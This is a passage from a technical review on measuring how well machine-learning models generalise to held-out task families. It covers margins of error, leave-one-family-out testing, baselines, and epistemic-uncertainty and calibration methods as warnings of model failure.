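A comparison between two models can be more precise than either model's score, because the same families tend to be hard for both. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference between the models' scores on each question. RLVE's main finding compares models on the same 50 environments. If two models' scores across those environments had a correlation of 0.8, the margin for the difference between them would be about 5 points, compared with 11 if the correlation were ignored.

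Researchers can also estimate the margin by repeatedly drawing whole families at random, with replacement, and recalculating the score. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) does this for 228 tasks in 79 families, using data from the evaluation organisation METR. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that resampling only the repeated attempts at each task greatly understates the uncertainty.

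These methods work poorly when there are few families. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual corrections. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. RLVE's test just reaches the minimum of 50, and the robot-arm experiment by Grigsby and colleagues held out only five families.

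### When no family fails

A perfect held-out score also has a margin of error. If a model fails on a fraction f of all families, the chance that 50 randomly drawn families include none of these is (1 − f)⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 0.058, so a model that passes all 50 could fail on about 6% of families.

A researcher would need to test 299 families without a failure to lower the bound to 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same number for tests of harmful outputs. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 families, more than seven times the number of environments in RLVE. The researcher also has to define failure in advance, for instance as accuracy no better than a trivial baseline.

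The calculation assumes independent draws from the population that the claim is about. Zeng and colleagues drew their 50 environments at random from the 400 they had written, so finding no failures would support a claim about environments like theirs. It would not support a 6% upper bound on the failure rate for ARC puzzles or another team's games. Held-out families that are variants of each other are not independent, so two of them provide less evidence than two unrelated families.

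### Leaving out one family at a time

A researcher with only a few task families can hold out each in turn, a method called leave-one-family-out testing. With five families, this means training five times, each time on four families, and testing on the remaining one. This prevents a lucky choice of held-out family from deciding the result, but it takes five training runs instead of one. The held-out family must also be kept out of the validation data, or it can still influence the choice of model.

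*Compiling Learning Problems into Adaptation Programs for Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, September 2026) used this method to test a system that chooses how to fine-tune a language model. The learning problems came from five families: new word meanings, facts, rules of behaviour, causal relationships and multi-step procedures. For each problem, the system could choose among four fine-tuning programs, which updated the early, middle or late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, or all layers with less capacity in each.

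Ramnauth and Scassellati scored a program by averaging four outcomes: whether the model learned the material, applied it in new contexts, avoided using it where it didn't belong and kept its other behaviour. A predictor had to choose the best program before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then changed the language model's weights, so its transfer was not zero-shot. The predictor, a set of decision trees, stayed fixed and based its choices on what it had learned from earlier problems.

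On new problems from familiar families, the predictor picked the best program 77% of the time. Its average score was 0.607, compared with 0.569 for always using one program and 0.618 for always picking the best one. On unseen families, it picked the best program only 14% of the time, below the roughly 25% expected from picking at random among four. Its average score fell to 0.533, below the 0.556 for always using one program.

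| Held-out family | Best program picked, family in training | Best program picked, family left out | Score of fixed program | Score of predictor, family left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of behaviour | 70% | 30% | 0.714 | 0.720 |
| Causal relationships | 90% | 10% | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Facts | 65% | 20% | 0.504 | 0.524 |
| Word meanings | 65% | 5% | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Procedures | 95% | 5% | 0.449 | 0.364 |

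Each family had 20 test problems, but a claim about unseen families rests on only five results, one per family. The fall in correct choices is still convincing, because it occurred in all five families and averaged 63 points, with a 95% margin of about 27. The comparison with the fixed program is much less certain. The predictor did slightly better on two families, the same on one and clearly worse on two. On average it did worse by 0.023, with a margin of about 0.056, so it could easily do better than the program on a sixth family.

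For word meanings, the predictor tended to rank the four programs in the opposite order to the true one, which is worse than ranking them at random. It had apparently learned a pattern from the other families that was wrong for this one.

### Checks on a held-out score

Comparing a network with a trivial baseline shows whether a respectable score merely reflects an easy test. The comparison can also expose a failure. For example, the permutation networks of Meng and colleagues scored about half as much as a baseline that always gives the most common answer. A fair baseline uses only the information available to the network. For tasks with support examples, it might copy the answer of the most similar example.

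To rule out overlap between training and test problems, a researcher must compare the generators as well as the problems, because puzzle families with different names can require the same method. Zeng and colleagues note that an earlier study also found benefits from adding environments but did not guarantee that its test problems came from unseen environments. If the training set includes families related to a test family, removing them and retraining shows how much they contributed.

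Changing one property at a time helps locate the cause of a failure. A random seed typically changes many things at once, and Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks built entirely by random generation limit the precision of research. They recommend combining random generation with factors that the researcher controls. In a sorting test, the researcher might keep the numbers and reverse only the order, or rename the symbols and keep the rule. If accuracy falls after the symbols are renamed, then the network relied on particular symbols.

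Longer inputs need a separate test, with an easy control such as copying a long list. If the network also fails to copy the list, its failure on a harder rule is weak evidence that it didn't learn the rule.

Testing the parts of a problem separately, as Willkomm and colleagues did with MLC's chains, shows what score to expect on the whole problem. If a network solves each of two steps 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it should solve the whole problem about 81% of the time. A score of 40% would suggest that it has trouble combining the steps.

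Repeated training runs show whether a result depends on chance in training. Resampling the test families can't show this, because every resample uses the same trained network. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) therefore reports variation between tasks separately from variation between runs. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that, in a subset of 20 problems, the same fine-tuning program came out best under all three random seeds only 40% of the time, so they averaged the results across seeds before comparing programs.

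Worst-family scores can show failures that an average hides, but the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 50 families and the test has 50 problems per family, the lowest score will typically be about 67%. Retesting the apparent worst family on fresh problems shows whether the weakness is real.

### What a network's uncertainty measures

A network that could detect its own failures could decline a task or ask for help when necessary. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that their predictor could return to a fixed program when its predictions are uncertain, though they did not test this.

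Uncertainty has two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the answers, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model of the task is right. A common way to separate them is to sample S plausible versions of a network's weights and compare their predictions p₁, …, p_S:

$$\mathrm{EU}=H\Big[\tfrac{1}{S}\sum_{s}p_s\Big]-\tfrac{1}{S}\sum_{s}H[p_s]$$

H is the entropy. If one version is certain that the answer is 3 and another is certain that it is 5, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each version's own prediction has none, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. If both versions give 3 and 5 equal odds, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric because the versions agree.

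In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (April 2026), Qchohi and Rossi applied this measure to the modulo-29 tasks of He and colleagues. They trained six-layer transformers on 32 to 512 tasks and sampled weights using two methods. IVON maintains a probability distribution over all the weights during training, while a Laplace approximation adds one over the last layer's weights after training.

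With few training tasks, most of the uncertainty was epistemic. With 256 or 512 tasks, epistemic uncertainty dropped sharply, and the networks became accurate on unseen tasks with familiar number pairs. Researchers can calculate the uncertainty without knowing the correct answers, so it could help them notice that a training run has begun to generalise.

Accuracy and uncertainty matched less closely on the hardest test, which combined unseen tasks with unseen number pairs. With IVON, accuracy on this test was competitive only when training included the largest shares of the possible pairs, but Qchohi and Rossi report the drop in uncertainty without limiting it to those cases. Some networks therefore seem to have made many errors despite low epistemic uncertainty.

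Epistemic uncertainty is also harder to interpret when the number of support examples varies. As that number grew from 1 to 32, accuracy rose steadily, but epistemic uncertainty rose and then fell. A network given one example can therefore have lower epistemic uncertainty than one given several, even though it is less accurate.

A simplified linear model in the same study helps to explain why low uncertainty is ambiguous. An answer counts as correct if its error is below a set tolerance. If the chance of a correct answer is p, the epistemic uncertainty is

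$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This uncertainty is highest at p = 0.5 and equals about 0.29 bits at both 5% and 95%. In this model, low uncertainty can therefore mean that the network is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Tracking uncertainty throughout training helps distinguish the two cases, because it rises and then falls as the model improves. The transformers' uncertainty also peaked before they became accurate.

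All the held-out tasks had the form ax + by, so the experiment tested only new settings within one family. Qchohi and Rossi urge caution about more complex cases. A natural next test would be to give the frozen networks a rule such as ax² + by and check whether their uncertainty rises along with their errors.

### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar tasks

Bayesian theory suggests that a network's confidence might not show when it is wrong. For instance, the memorising estimator built from the tasks w = 1 and w = 3 assigns more probability to w = 3 as it receives more examples of w = 5. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) explains that, more generally, predictions can concentrate away from the truth and become "confidently wrong" if the set of available models is too restrictive.

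More training data of the same kind can make a network's uncertainty a weaker warning that a task is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that with enough familiar data, uncertainty about a model's parameters disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Epistemic uncertainty is about which answer is right, not whether the input resembles the training data. A network trained on millions of tasks from one generator may therefore show little epistemic uncertainty on a task from another.

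Several studies of ordinary networks found this kind of misplaced confidence. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), classifiers were fairly well calibrated on familiar data, but all the fully connected networks with a standard activation function gave extreme probabilities on unfamiliar data. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) found that correcting a network's confidence on familiar data could make its uncertainty estimates worse on unfamiliar data.

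A popular alternative is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree, but networks trained the same way can make the same mistakes. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained networks kept agreeing on shifted data even as their errors grew. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that, in two simplified training regimes, disagreement depends on the training procedure rather than on true epistemic uncertainty.

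Disagreement between models is probably more informative when the models have different origins. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined questions that a language model answered consistently. Other language models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones, so measuring disagreement caught some confident errors that checking the model's own consistency had missed. Models trained on similar data could still agree on a wrong answer.

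Networks trained on simulated data are the most similar to meta-trained networks, and they have the same weakness. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for training them, explains that when real data differ from the simulations, the output may no longer correspond to any coherent Bayesian update, so the stated uncertainty loses its usual meaning. The software can compare new data with the simulations and flag unusual cases. A similar check could flag unusual puzzles, but it would depend on which features the researcher compared. It might miss a new chain of familiar grammar rules, for example.

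### Testing confidence on new tasks

The support examples offer a more direct check because their answers are known. A network can predict each answer from the examples before it, and its mistakes provide evidence about the new task itself. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (October 2026) builds on this idea by training a small transformer, CalibFormer, to compare a language model's predictions on the support examples with the correct answers and then adjust the language model's confidence.

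Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers but only 60% of them are right, that group's gap is 30 points. CalibFormer was trained on 10 tasks and three models, and it significantly reduced calibration error on unseen tasks and models without further training. This is encouraging evidence that a calibrator can transfer, but it covers only classification, and the adjustment occasionally made a well-calibrated model slightly worse.

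Success on the support examples can also mislead if the queries are harder. Solving an example with one operation is weak evidence that the network's confidence on a chain of three is justified. The check works best when the examples resemble the queries in length and structure and the network has to predict each answer before seeing it.

Another kind of test measures whether uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar inputs. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. *probly* (November 2026), a paper on uncertainty software, uses AUROC to compare methods on images, with separate results for inputs close to the training data and inputs far from it. Methods that train a network to output its own epistemic uncertainty directly were among the worst.

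For zero-shot transfer, it is more informative to test whether a network's uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones within held-out families than whether it flags unfamiliar inputs. A network that transfers well will solve many unfamiliar tasks, so a warning on every one of them would be useless.

A network's low uncertainty is most trustworthy when the new task comes from the same generator researchers used to check its calibration, and the network also predicts similar support examples correctly. Low uncertainty is weak evidence of a correct answer if the task may break a convention that all the training tasks shared. Even with a familiar generator, good average calibration can hide failures on rare tasks.

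A developer who wants to use uncertainty as a safeguard can choose a cutoff on some held-out task families and test it on others. The network answers only when its uncertainty is below the cutoff, and the developer records how often it answers and how often those answers are right in each family. Suppose it answers 60% of all problems and gets 95% of those right. If it answers every problem in one family but gets only 20% of them right, the cutoff does not protect against errors in that family.
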